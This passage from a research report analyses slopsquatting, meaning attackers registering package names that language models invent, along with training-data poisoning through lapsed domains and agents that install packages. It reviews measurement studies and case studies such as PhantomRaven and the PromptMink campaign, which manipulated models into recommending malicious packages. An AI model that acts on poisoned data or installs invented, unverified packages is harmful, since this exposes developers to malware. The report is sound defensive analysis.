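Newer work gives little sign that checking downloaded files has become routine. LAION released its revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It has 5.5 billion rows and, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, lists a hash beside each address. But the downloader in *Theia* (2026) does not compare files with the originals. *BaRA* computes a SHA-256 hash for every file, but uses it to find duplicates.

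Dataset makers also continue to release lists of links. According to LAION's *Open by default*, the LAION-BVD dataset includes 1.3 billion video addresses, and LAION has downloaded 80 million of the videos. The addresses are on video platforms, whose domains are unlikely to lapse, though an uploader can delete a video.

Governments have adopted the researchers' recommendations almost unchanged. The most detailed government text is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises dataset makers to attach a cryptographic hash to every item, and downloaders to discard any item that fails the check. It also advises makers to revisit the addresses periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. This could remove expired domains from the list before a stranger buys them, but it protects only people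 who use the updated list. The advice on split-view poisoning does not address the good pictures lost to the hash check, which are the main reason a trainer might leave it off.

### Content that was bad from the start

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. Such checks miss any modification made before publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026. A picture that an attacker replaced before collection would pass every later check.

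The date of the hash therefore matters as much as the date of the dataset. LAION-5B's makers assembled it from web crawls up to September 2022 and computed the image hashes in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had warned them. They had not kept the original images, so they hashed what the URLs returned in early 2023. If a domain had changed owners in the meantime, the new owner's image would have received a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues also published their own hashes for datasets where they had original or nearly original files, which shortens the period in which a swapped image could go undetected but does not always eliminate it.

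LAION-5B also contained harmful material that no integrity check could have caught. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared its hashes with about 16 million from child-protection organisations and others from the Stanford researcher. It removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. Because these links had been in the dataset from the beginning, a downloader with strict checking would have accepted any picture that had not changed.

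LAION already had the hashes, which made the clean-up easier because its staff could identify the links without opening any of the pictures. The same method would work for a poisoned picture, but only if somebody had already identified the file.

Crawled snapshots need other protections. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues propose delaying a snapshot's release so that moderators' corrections can be applied first. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Delays are much less useful against a lapsed domain, because no moderator watches the site and the new owner can leave a page up for as long as the registration lasts.

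The remaining defence is to check the content itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends quarantining outside data while automated tests look for signs of poisoning. It also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating when one behaves differently, but acknowledges that this may cost too much for lower-risk uses. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners recommend relying on agreement between many websites for crawled data. They advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled datasets not to use them until there is some system for establishing trust. Developers of large language models can hardly follow that advice because they depend on such crawls.

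## How often models invent package names

When a model invents a package name, researchers call the error package hallucination. Registering such names to exploit the error is called slopsquatting, from "slop", slang for careless AI output. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025), Seth Larson suggested the term "slopsquatting" in a conversation with Nesbitt in April 2025, and it caught on after Nesbitt posted it online.

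### How a wrong name gets written

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking from those it computes are likely to follow the text so far. It generates the package name after "pip install", the command that fetches a package from PyPI, in the same way. Unless it has a search tool, it doesn't check the name against the registry. This hardly matters for a popular package, because the training data contain the exact name many times. For an obscure one, the model may have learned little more than the topic and the naming habits of the programming language, and a made-up name that fits both can get a higher probability than the real one.

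Related packages often have names built from the same parts, which a model can easily combine into a name that doesn't exist. In an example from Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote JavaScript for the monitoring toolkit OpenTelemetry. The code loaded two real packages, `@opentelemetry/sdk-metrics` and `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, and one that follows the same pattern but doesn't exist, `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`. An outsider could not have exploited this name, because the part before the slash is a scope, a prefix under which only its owner can publish.

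Python adds another source of confusion because a package can be installed under one name and imported under another. The image library Pillow, for example, is installed as `Pillow` but loaded with `import PIL`. Every program that uses a library contains its import name, while the package name may appear only in the installation notes, so a model can easily put the import name into an install command. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model turned the import path of a Google library into a package name that did not exist on PyPI.

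### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), who presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models that were among the best at coding in early 2024. Three were commercial GPT models from OpenAI, and the other 13 were open models that anyone could download. About half the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Another model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

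The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from install commands, which appeared in only about 7% of the output. They got most of the names by asking the model that wrote each sample which packages were needed, once given the code and once given only the original question. They then compared every name with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024.

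Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were of invented packages, with 205,474 distinct names among them. On average, 5.2% of the commercial models' package mentions were invented, compared with 21.7% of the open models'. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% and 36%.

Of the 76,489 distinct names that models invented for Python, only 133 belonged to packages that had existed when the models were trained and had since disappeared from PyPI, though Spracklen and colleagues had expected many. Invented names therefore overlap very little with the deleted packages that JFrog counted, and an attacker who claims one group gets very little of the other. Confusion between languages explained more of the names, since 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, though all eight other registries checked added less than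 1%.

Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Only 13% were within two edits of a real package name (an edit adds, removes or replaces one character), and nearly half were at least six edits away. A filter designed to catch typosquatting would have missed most of them. Models that named a wider variety of packages also tended to invent more, which would fit with the errors coming mainly from attempts to name obscure packages.

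### Why repeated inventions matter more

An attacker has to register an invented name before a victim's model produces it, so a name that comes up only once is useless to the attacker. The 205,474 distinct names in the 2024 study appeared an average of just over two times each. If those appearances had been spread evenly, registering any one name would have reached almost no victims.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times, using four of the models. The same invented name came back more than once in 58% of cases. It came back all ten times in 43% and never in 39%, so fairly few cases fell in between.

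These figures probably overstate how persistent a typical invented name is. The researchers started from prompts that had already produced an invented name once, and such a sample is much more likely to include names a model produces every time than names it produces rarely. This bias is reasonable for judging risk, since developers are also more likely to encounter the persistent names.

A bigger concern is the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. In their main tests, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. If the repeat test also used 0.01, the low temperature caused some of the repetition.

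Random sampling is unlikely to explain every invented name, because a wrong name is often the model's best guess. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026), eight small open models were set to always choose the most probable token, and the average rate at which they mentioned invented packages fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%. Still, running each prompt several times on current models at ordinary settings would be more useful than measuring another overall rate. Churilov's 2026 replication doesn't provide this test, because it took only one answer per prompt.

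### Five models in April 2026

Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the first three. It reports the mention rate and the generation rate, which is the share of answers that contain at least one invented package. The last column of the table, calculated from Churilov's figures, shows the generation rate without refused prompts.

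| Model | Mention rate | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Generation rate | Refused prompts | Generation rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
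| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention rate of the five models but the lowest generation rate. It named about 19,600 packages, of which 982 were invented, a mention rate of 5.02%. The invented names appeared in roughly 860 answers, which gives a generation rate of 2.15% across all 39,969 prompts. However, the model refused about 12,600 of those prompts, and a refusal can't contain an invented package name. Among the roughly 27,400 prompts it answered, the rate was 3.1%, in the middle of the group.

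Churilov also counts empty answers and answers of "none" as "refused". In the original study, models were told to reply "None" when a question needed no code, so some of these answers may have been correct.

The differences in mention rate between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are small enough that they could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the larger model in a family usually does better. Churilov first attributed this to Haiku having extra reasoning time, but withdrew that explanation because neither Claude model had extra reasoning time, and has no other explanation.

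Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the commercial models of 2024, and that the large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. The conclusion about the gap depends on a single open model, DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison with 2024 differs by language. The three GPT models of 2024 invented package names at average rates of about 4.5% in Python and 6.0% in JavaScript, while the five models of 2026 average about 5.3% and 2.4%. If the two studies are comparable, models now invent JavaScript packages at less than half the earlier rate but have not improved in Python.

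Churilov suggests that Python is harder because its package names follow several conventions and often differ from import names. Measurement error that affects only Python could also explain part of the gap.

### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models, which suggested that an attacker would have to target each model separately. Churilov's newer data look worse in this respect, with 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

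These 104 names are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the replication, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. So even when most invented names are invented by only one model, a large share of the ones developers see can come from a short common list. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either had invented, well above the overlap for any other pair of models.

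The shared names also look different from the typical invented name from 2024. More than half (54) are a single edit away from a registered package, and these account for most of the mentions. Part of the difference may be that the registries are crowded. PyPI now has 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so almost any short string is close to a registered name.

Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. Companies train on much the same public text, so if tutorials call a package by an informal name, every model learns it. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. Four of the npm names belong to the web framework Ember. Code can import Ember modules such as `@ember/service`, but they come inside Ember's main package, not as separate packages.

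Churilov writes that registering one such name would reach users of all five models, which is right but gives little indication of how many users. The 88 Python names appeared about 28 times each in roughly 100,000 Python answers. The chance of being given a particular name would be much higher for a developer working on the relevant topic and close to zero for everyone else.

The figure of 104 replaces a widely repeated count of 127. Churilov's stored data gave 139 names rather than 127. Of these, 26 came only from correct import statements, five belonged to packages that already existed, and four dropped out for other reasons, leaving 104. News coverage such as *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026) also repeated that 53 of the shared names were still free to register. That number came from reviews of the old list by PyPI and the security company Socket. Churilov has not re-estimated it, partly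 because only the registries know which names they block. The older range of 4.62% to 6.10% for the mention rate is also out of date, though it still appeared in the programme of an October 2026 conference held by OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation.

### How the method changes the number

Churilov's corrections show how much the checking method can inflate a reported rate. The first versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025 and counted 1,394 invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5. The new version counts 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages in code that would have worked. Another 51 belonged to packages that existed before the model named them but were missing from the old lists. Most of the others were strings that no registry would accept as package names. The corrections lowered the rates of all five models by about a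 fifth.

The new version checks names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds on 7 and 8 November. A name counts as absent only if every check failed to find it. Live checks have the opposite weakness to old lists, because they can miss an invented name that somebody registered between April, when the model produced it, and November. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer and found 25 names that were registered later.

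Churilov matched import names with packages using a table of about 1,157 common names, so a correct import of a rarer library still counts as an invention. This error can only inflate the Python rate. The count also misses some real inventions because it includes only the first package in a `pip install` command and ignores several other installers.

The 2024 and 2026 studies also collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists of packages, and ignored import statements because these name modules, not packages. Churilov took the names from the code and install commands. GPT-4 Turbo supplied about four names per Python sample in 2024, while the 2026 models averaged fewer than one per answer. A model asked for a list may name packages it would never have used in code. The two studies' rates support only a rough comparison, although Churilov treats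 them as directly comparable.

Modules that come with the programming language are also miscounted. Python's `math` and `json`, for example, are not on PyPI, so a simple lookup counts them as invented. Djire and colleagues found that this mistake raised the average Python rate of their eight small models from 24.7% to 32.3%, and by up to 9.4 percentage points when the models revised their own answers. They conclude that earlier studies overstated Python rates by that much, but the correction can't be applied to other models. GPT-4 Turbo's whole rate was only 3.59%, which is smaller than the correction, and none of Churilov's candidate names turned out to be built-in modules.

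The format of package names can also affect how often models get them wrong. PHP package names combine a vendor and a package. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports a high rate of invented PHP names in four older models, mainly because the models often gave only part of the name. It also found invented JavaScript packages in web addresses that load a package directly into a page, which a count of install commands would miss. The number of these ranged from 24 for GPT-4o-mini to 200 for a Llama-based model.

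*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the clearest warning that errors in extracting package names can inflate the measured rate of invention. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a developer's own machine. The first version of the detector flagged invented packages in 79% of runs, even after a retry, but it had counted ordinary English words and abbreviations such as `np` (for NumPy) as package names. Better extraction cut the figure to 57%, and a table of 24 import names helped cut it to about 29%. The test prompts and the detector's software also changed between versions, so these two fixes may not account for the whole drop.

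Half of the packages that Raj and Sahu still flagged existed on PyPI. A classifier had marked these as suspicious because of their names and sparse public records, and Raj and Sahu describe them as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 36 of these 90 flags were for `pil`, the name correct code uses to import Pillow. The share of invented packages in their runs falls from 21.7% to about 11% if we count only names that PyPI did not have.

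### What the models were asked

The choice of prompts can change the result even when the checking is sound. In Churilov's replication, questions that a model wrote from package descriptions produced mention rates of about 5%, roughly twice the rate for questions from Stack Overflow. In 2024, the Stack Overflow questions mostly produced the higher rates. CodeLlama 7B, for instance, invented 33% of its Python packages on Stack Overflow questions and 22% on model-written ones.

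One possible reason is that newer models have seen the Stack Overflow questions and their answers in training. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the 2026 models may have trained on both sets. Churilov warns that this would make the measured rates too low. A new set of questions would settle this, but the replication did not include one.

All 16 models in the 2024 study also invented Python package names more often for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this at least partly to training data that ended too early. But the same questions still produced higher rates of invented names in 2026, when they were about three years old. Recent packages may have less written about them, or those questions may be harder for some other reason.

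Prompts that invite a mistake produce far higher error rates. Raj and Sahu's small model failed on none of 20 data-engineering tasks, but on 73% of the prompts in its worst category of misleading prompts. When Djire and colleagues told their models to install packages that don't exist, Mistral 7B's mention rate for Python rose from 12% to 66%. A developer who half remembers a package's name might make a similar request, but a model that repeats the user's mistake has not invented the name, so these rates shouldn't be mixed with those for ordinary questions.

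Rates for the same two models can differ widely between studies. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had earlier asked various models 2,500 questions in several programming languages, as Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while the 2024 study reported 5.76% and 4.05% for Python.

### Small models, newer models and agents

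Djire and colleagues provide the best recent figures for small open models. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and checked the package names against registry lists from 4 March 2026. Mistral 7B invented 16.1% of the packages it named, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented 47.9%. In each of the three model families they tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Rates also varied widely by programming language, from 7.6% for Mistral 7B in JavaScript to 63.1% for the smallest Qwen model in Rust.

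So the improvement that Churilov reports for open models does not extend to models that people run on modest hardware. However, the models in this test were old by 2026, and the researchers asked for lists of packages, which may have raised the rates. Longer lists also counted for more in the totals, and the rate for Rust falls from 63.1% to 39.8% if every prompt counts equally.

There seems to be no comparable measurement for the strongest current models. The models Churilov tested include two smaller, cheaper ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money, and the Claude models ran without extended thinking. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer model during the test or shortly afterwards. The results cover quick answers from models available in April 2026, and more capable models have come out since.

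Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* included a larger Claude Opus 4 model and GPT-5.4, but tested only 30 package names, all already known to be invented. Between 0% and 87% of attempts failed, depending on the model, and a small local model did worst. When the models could look up names with a tool, 2 of 299 attempts failed. The test was a demonstration of Rubino's own lookup tool, so it is weak evidence for the size of the improvement, though one would expect some improvement.

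Agents that search before they install are the most important gap, because they can also run the install command themselves. *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages*, from the security vendor TrendAI, describes how Anthropic's Claude Code searched the web to confirm a package, and how OpenAI's Codex CLI used failed imports and test errors to filter out nonexistent packages. It concludes that such checks reduce invented packages but don't eliminate them. Failed imports also expose an invented package only while its name is unregistered. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code may run before any test does.

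The risk also depends on how often an agent needs a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined code changes that agents proposed to real software projects. The agents' code imported libraries in 29.5% of the proposals but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, since most projects already had what the agents needed. An agent working on an existing project therefore has far fewer occasions to invent a package than a chatbot answering questions from scratch. But the 1.3% counts only dependencies that ended up in a proposal. An agent may also install a package, find that it doesn't help and remove it, and the package could already have run its code by then.

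## Invented package names that were registered

Security companies have used "slopsquatting" for several different kinds of package registration, some of which may have nothing to do with language models. The table sorts the main cases by the strength of the evidence that a model invented the name.

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Who registered it? | Did anyone install it? | Known harm |
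|---|---|---|---|---|
| `react-codeshift` (npm, January 2026) | Almost certainly | A researcher | Probably a few times a day | None |
| `huggingface-cli` (PyPI, December 2023) | Yes, repeatedly, though people could also guess it | A researcher | Yes, probably thousands of times | None |
| One npm name from Churilov's tests (2026) | Yes | Unknown, but the package contained malware | Unknown | Unknown |
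| `unused-imports` (npm, 2025) | Plausible but untested | Someone who says it was for research | Probably | Collected data without consent |
| Flood of about 800 npm packages (August 2026) | No direct evidence | An unidentified attacker | Unknown | None reported |

### huggingface-cli

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributes the command-line tool `huggingface-cli` as part of a package called `huggingface_hub`. Models repeatedly gave the install command as `pip install huggingface-cli`, but PyPI had no package of that name. In December 2023 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, uploaded an empty package under that name.

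By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, contained the wrong command, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). A Hugging Face project also used the empty package until Lanyado alerted the company.

Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months, while an article in The Register published the same day said more than 15,000. To estimate and subtract downloads by automated scanners, Lanyado had also uploaded a package with a meaningless name that nobody would install on purpose. Lanyado's post doesn't give that package's download count, so nobody else can repeat the subtraction or explain the gap between the two totals.

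Some of the real installations may also have started without a model. The tool's command is `huggingface-cli`, so a person might reasonably guess that the package has the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that the downloads could have come from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. Anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions got the name from a document, and how it got there is unknown. The experiment showed that a name models invent can attract many installations, but it did not show how many of them the models caused.

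Lanyado's results also help explain why all the documented cases are on PyPI and npm, where anyone can register almost any unused name. Packages for the programming language Go take their names from a web domain or an account on a code host, which often already has an owner. GPT-4 invented a package in 1,150 answers about Go, but an outsider could have exploited the invented name in only 109 of them.

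### What a download count includes

Registry download counts include downloads by mirrors (servers that keep copies of packages) and security scanners, which also inflated the counts for JFrog's empty packages. According to Eriksen in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, a new npm package gets 60 to 100 of these automated downloads on its first day and then none.

Real installations can inflate the count too. Companies often test software on servers that reinstall every dependency each time, so a single project with a wrong name in its dependency list might account for hundreds of downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. The pattern over time is more useful, since downloads that continue after the first few days suggest that something still refers to the name.

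### react-codeshift

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, used that pattern to study a name that had spread through agent skills. Many skills include commands for npx, a program that comes with npm and can download and run a package in one step. Eriksen searched for public commands that named packages nobody had published, and repeatedly found `react-codeshift`. The name appears to combine `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically.

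Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a single change to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review, and at least two of them included instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift`. This is unusually good evidence that a model invented the name, because most invented names can't be traced to their origin in this way.

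When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it. Most were direct copies of the original, and none was a major project. About 100 had kept the file in the same place, one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) wrongly reports that 237 repositories automatically downloaded the package, when Eriksen had counted repositories that mentioned it.

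The empty package had about 74 downloads on the day of its release and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, because downloads of an unwanted package normally stop after the first day. But there were only twelve later downloads, and the count doesn't show whether they came from agents, people who ran the command, or researchers curious about the package.

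The case also shows that a mistake can last without a model repeating it. As far as anyone knows, one model wrote the name once, and people then spread it by copying files. Tests that ask models the same question many times would miss a name like this.

### unused-imports

The best-known malicious example is `unused-imports`, whose name resembles that of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for the code checker ESLint. It was one of 126 npm packages that the security company Koi Security discovered in October 2025 and named PhantomRaven. The packages had been downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. They looked harmless on npm, but installing one also fetched a second package from the publisher's server. The second package ran automatically and collected information about the computer.

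Koi argued that the publisher had chosen names that AI assistants invent. For example, an assistant might offer `unused-imports` as a simpler alternative to the full name. Koi also said some victims had installed PhantomRaven packages because an AI recommended them. But its report includes no model output containing the name and doesn't explain how Koi knew why those victims chose the packages. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often models suggest `unused-imports`, though one would be easy to run.

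People could easily make the same mistake without a model. ESLint's configuration files often omit the `eslint-plugin-` prefix, so a developer may have seen the short form many times. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages from the same publisher, many of which also had the names of real add-ons without their prefixes. They call this slopsquatting, but they explain one group of names as a bet that developers will leave out the prefix when typing.

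Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) describes another 83 packages from the campaign, including some that borrowed the names of companies such as Adobe and Airbnb. One jumped from version 1.0.3 to 99.0.0. Inflated version numbers are typical of dependency confusion, because a badly configured installer may choose the higher version. PhantomRaven probably used a mixture of tricks, and some of its names may well be ones that models invent.

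The harm is also less clear than the first reports suggested. Koi reported that the code stole access tokens for GitHub, npm and other services. Misal and Raj later found that it collected email addresses, network details and information about automated build systems, but that no passwords or other secrets appeared to have left the victims' machines. They compared samples from all four waves of the campaign, including `unused-imports`, and 257 of the code's 259 lines were identical, so their finding about secrets probably applies to that package too.

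In March 2026 the packages' author told Endor Labs, Misal and Raj's company, that there had been no malicious intent and that the data was meant to show companies they were vulnerable, perhaps in return for a reward. Misal and Raj softened their wording but remained critical. The packages showed no sign of being research, collected far more data than was needed to record an installation, and came from more than 50 disposable accounts. Users might reasonably consider it harmful that their computers sent details to a stranger, even without malicious intent.

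The 86,000 downloads average about 680 per package. Eriksen estimates that mirrors and scanners would account for 60 to 100 of those on the first day, and more if each new version attracted them again. Many of the rest could be real installations. *What is Slopsquatting?*, by Durnas, reports that `unused-imports` was getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. npm has replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, but it isn't clear whether that happened before or after the count. Durnas, who also works at Aikido, suspects slopsquatting but acknowledges that nobody can prove what the publisher intended.

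### The August 2026 flood

The largest campaign to be called slopsquatting appeared on npm in early August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes more than 700 packages published within 48 hours, and the group was soon tracking 788. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 components. The packages carried a downloader known as WEL1DROPPER, which worked on Windows, macOS and Linux and fetched further malware that could take control of the computer and steal data.

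These packages were clearly malicious, but the evidence that models invented their names is weak. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), described the names as either "AI slop squatted" or "randomly generated". Sonatype, which studied the naming more closely, doesn't mention names invented by models. It found that the attacker had apparently automated the work, combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words and publishing a few packages from each of many accounts.

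Registering a random combination of plausible words is slopsquatting only if models also produce that name. The attacker may have used a language model to make up the names, but a victim's model would still have to produce the same name independently. Someone trying to exploit invented names would do much better to register ones that models are known to repeat than hundreds of random combinations.

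Churilov's data allow a rough check. The five models in that study invented 536 distinct npm names in April 2026, and people had registered only three of them by early November. So at most three of the invented names could have been part of the August flood, assuming npm left some trace of the packages it removed. This is weak evidence, because Churilov's general programming questions would seldom have led a model to write about payment services.

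Dependency confusion seems to explain the names better. One name began with "dolyame", the name of a Russian instalment-payment service. OpenSourceMalware found that the malware contained addresses belonging to a Russian bank and a Russian payments company. One of the bank's addresses included "nexus", which is also the name of a popular program for hosting private packages. Many of the packages had version numbers beginning with 35, high enough to outrank most companies' internal versions. The attacker may have been guessing at the names of the bank's private packages.

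Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* describes an earlier dependency-confusion campaign, from May 2026, whose code contained comments in Russian, though that doesn't prove a connection. OpenSourceMalware cautions that the addresses could also be decoys or simple connection tests. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype identified a victim of the August campaign.

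### How often invented names get registered

Security companies report the striking cases, so individual cases can't show how common registration is. Churilov could measure it partly because of an accident. A list of names that all five tested models had invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed public until 7 November. Thousands of other invented names from the same tests had never been published. If attackers were collecting names from research, they should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

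Churilov wrote the analysis plan before checking the registries. By 7 November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished names (24 of 2,178). The 24 unpublished names were typically registered after about three months.

Names that all five models invent may be more attractive to register than the rest, so the main test compared published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four models had invented. None of the 87 published names had been registered, while 2 of the 101 unpublished ones had.

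These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Churilov calculates that the test could reliably have detected an effect only if publication had raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The simpler comparison of all 2,282 names is compatible with an increase of up to 4.2 percentage points, which would be nearly five times the usual rate. The leak was also obscure. The archived copy of the list had 20 downloads, and one person had copied the repository. A list that appeared in the news might attract more interest.

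Another limitation is that the experiment included only names that a model had invented. Churilov didn't measure how quickly people register similar names that no model had suggested. Developers register short, sensible names all the time, so the 1% may partly or entirely reflect the ordinary rate at which they do so. Some of those developers may also have asked a model what to call their project.

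For the same reason, a registration is weak evidence of intent. Churilov did not inspect the packages behind 22 of the 24 unpublished names with new owners. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation, and the last was an npm package that contained malware, which npm has removed. The one published name that somebody registered also led to an empty package. The malware package is the clearest known case of somebody registering a name with malware after a model had invented it. But it could be a coincidence, since nothing shows that the attacker got the name from a model. There is also no public record of who installed the package.

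Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives an example of an innocent registration. Schipper looked up four names that a research paper had presented in August 2026 as typical inventions, and all four existed on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is `tabula-py`. `tabula` itself formats tables as plain text, and its author last updated it in 2012, long before anyone could have been trying to exploit a language model.

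Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders before the tests. The other ten had been on PyPI, and their packages are gone. A developer who received one of these suggestions in April 2026 would not have installed the old malware, but might have done so if a similar model had made the suggestion earlier.

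These 23 names don't necessarily come from past slopsquatting attacks. Many malicious packages imitate the names of popular ones, and models get names wrong in similar ways, so an attacker hoping for typing errors could easily have chosen the same name. The models may also have learned some of the names from text written while the packages were online. The names do show that removing a malicious package doesn't stop models from recommending it.

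### Confirmed harm

In *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) reports that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn, and that an attacker had already registered the name and filled the package with malware. The engineer looked at the source code first, as company rules required, saw that the project was only a few days old and had hardly any downloads, and didn't install it. The account is second-hand and doesn't identify the package, so nobody outside the company can check whether a model invented the name or what the code did.

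No confirmed case seems to have become public between September and early December 2026. 張's overview from October includes no registered invented name more recent than `react-codeshift`. It does describe PromptMink, a campaign attributed to North Korean hackers, who published malicious packages with documentation written to make language models recommend them. The attackers chose the package names themselves, so blocking names invented by models would not have stopped the campaign.

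The public record therefore contains no confirmed case in which a model invented a package name, an attacker registered it, and somebody suffered damage after installing it on the model's advice. The closest cases are `huggingface-cli`, which was installed but contained no malware, and the malicious npm package in Churilov's data, which has no known victim.

That is somewhat reassuring after nearly three years of publicity, but attacks may have gone unnoticed. Lanyado, who knew of no real attack in March 2024, told The Register that such attacks are hard to identify because they leave few traces. An investigator who finds a malicious package on a developer's computer can usually see when it arrived and which command installed it. But unless the developer kept the conversation with the assistant, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the assistant invented the package name.

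## Invented web addresses

Language models invent web addresses much as they invent package names, by continuing a familiar pattern. Most of the invented addresses are useless to an attacker because their domains already have owners. The dangerous ones contain a phantom domain, which nobody has registered yet.

### Which part of the address is wrong

A model can get the domain, subdomain or path of a web address wrong. In `https://login.example.com/account/reset`, the domain is `example.com`, which its owner leases from a registrar. The owner can create any number of subdomains under it, such as `login.example.com`. The path, `/account/reset`, identifies a page on the server.

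A browser first looks up `login.example.com` in the domain name system. If the domain or subdomain doesn't exist, the lookup normally fails and the browser stops. If the lookup succeeds, the browser connects to the server and requests the path. If the path doesn't exist, the server normally returns a "404 not found" page.

An attacker can't exploit a wrong path or subdomain on somebody else's domain, because only the domain's owner can add the missing page or subdomain. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* therefore classes missing files on valid domains as a cause of broken features, separately from names that an attacker could take over. *Phantom Squatting*, a CircleID commentary by the computer scientist Nabil Benamar, overlooks this difference and gives a documentation page on a company's own domain as its example of a link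 that attackers could register.

Shared platforms are an exception, because anyone can create pages under the platform's domain. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the AI search engine Perplexity, when asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, listed a fake page hosted on Google Sites above the real one. The fake page already existed, so Perplexity had not invented the address, but a scammer could just as easily create a page at an invented path on such a platform.

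### Two million addresses

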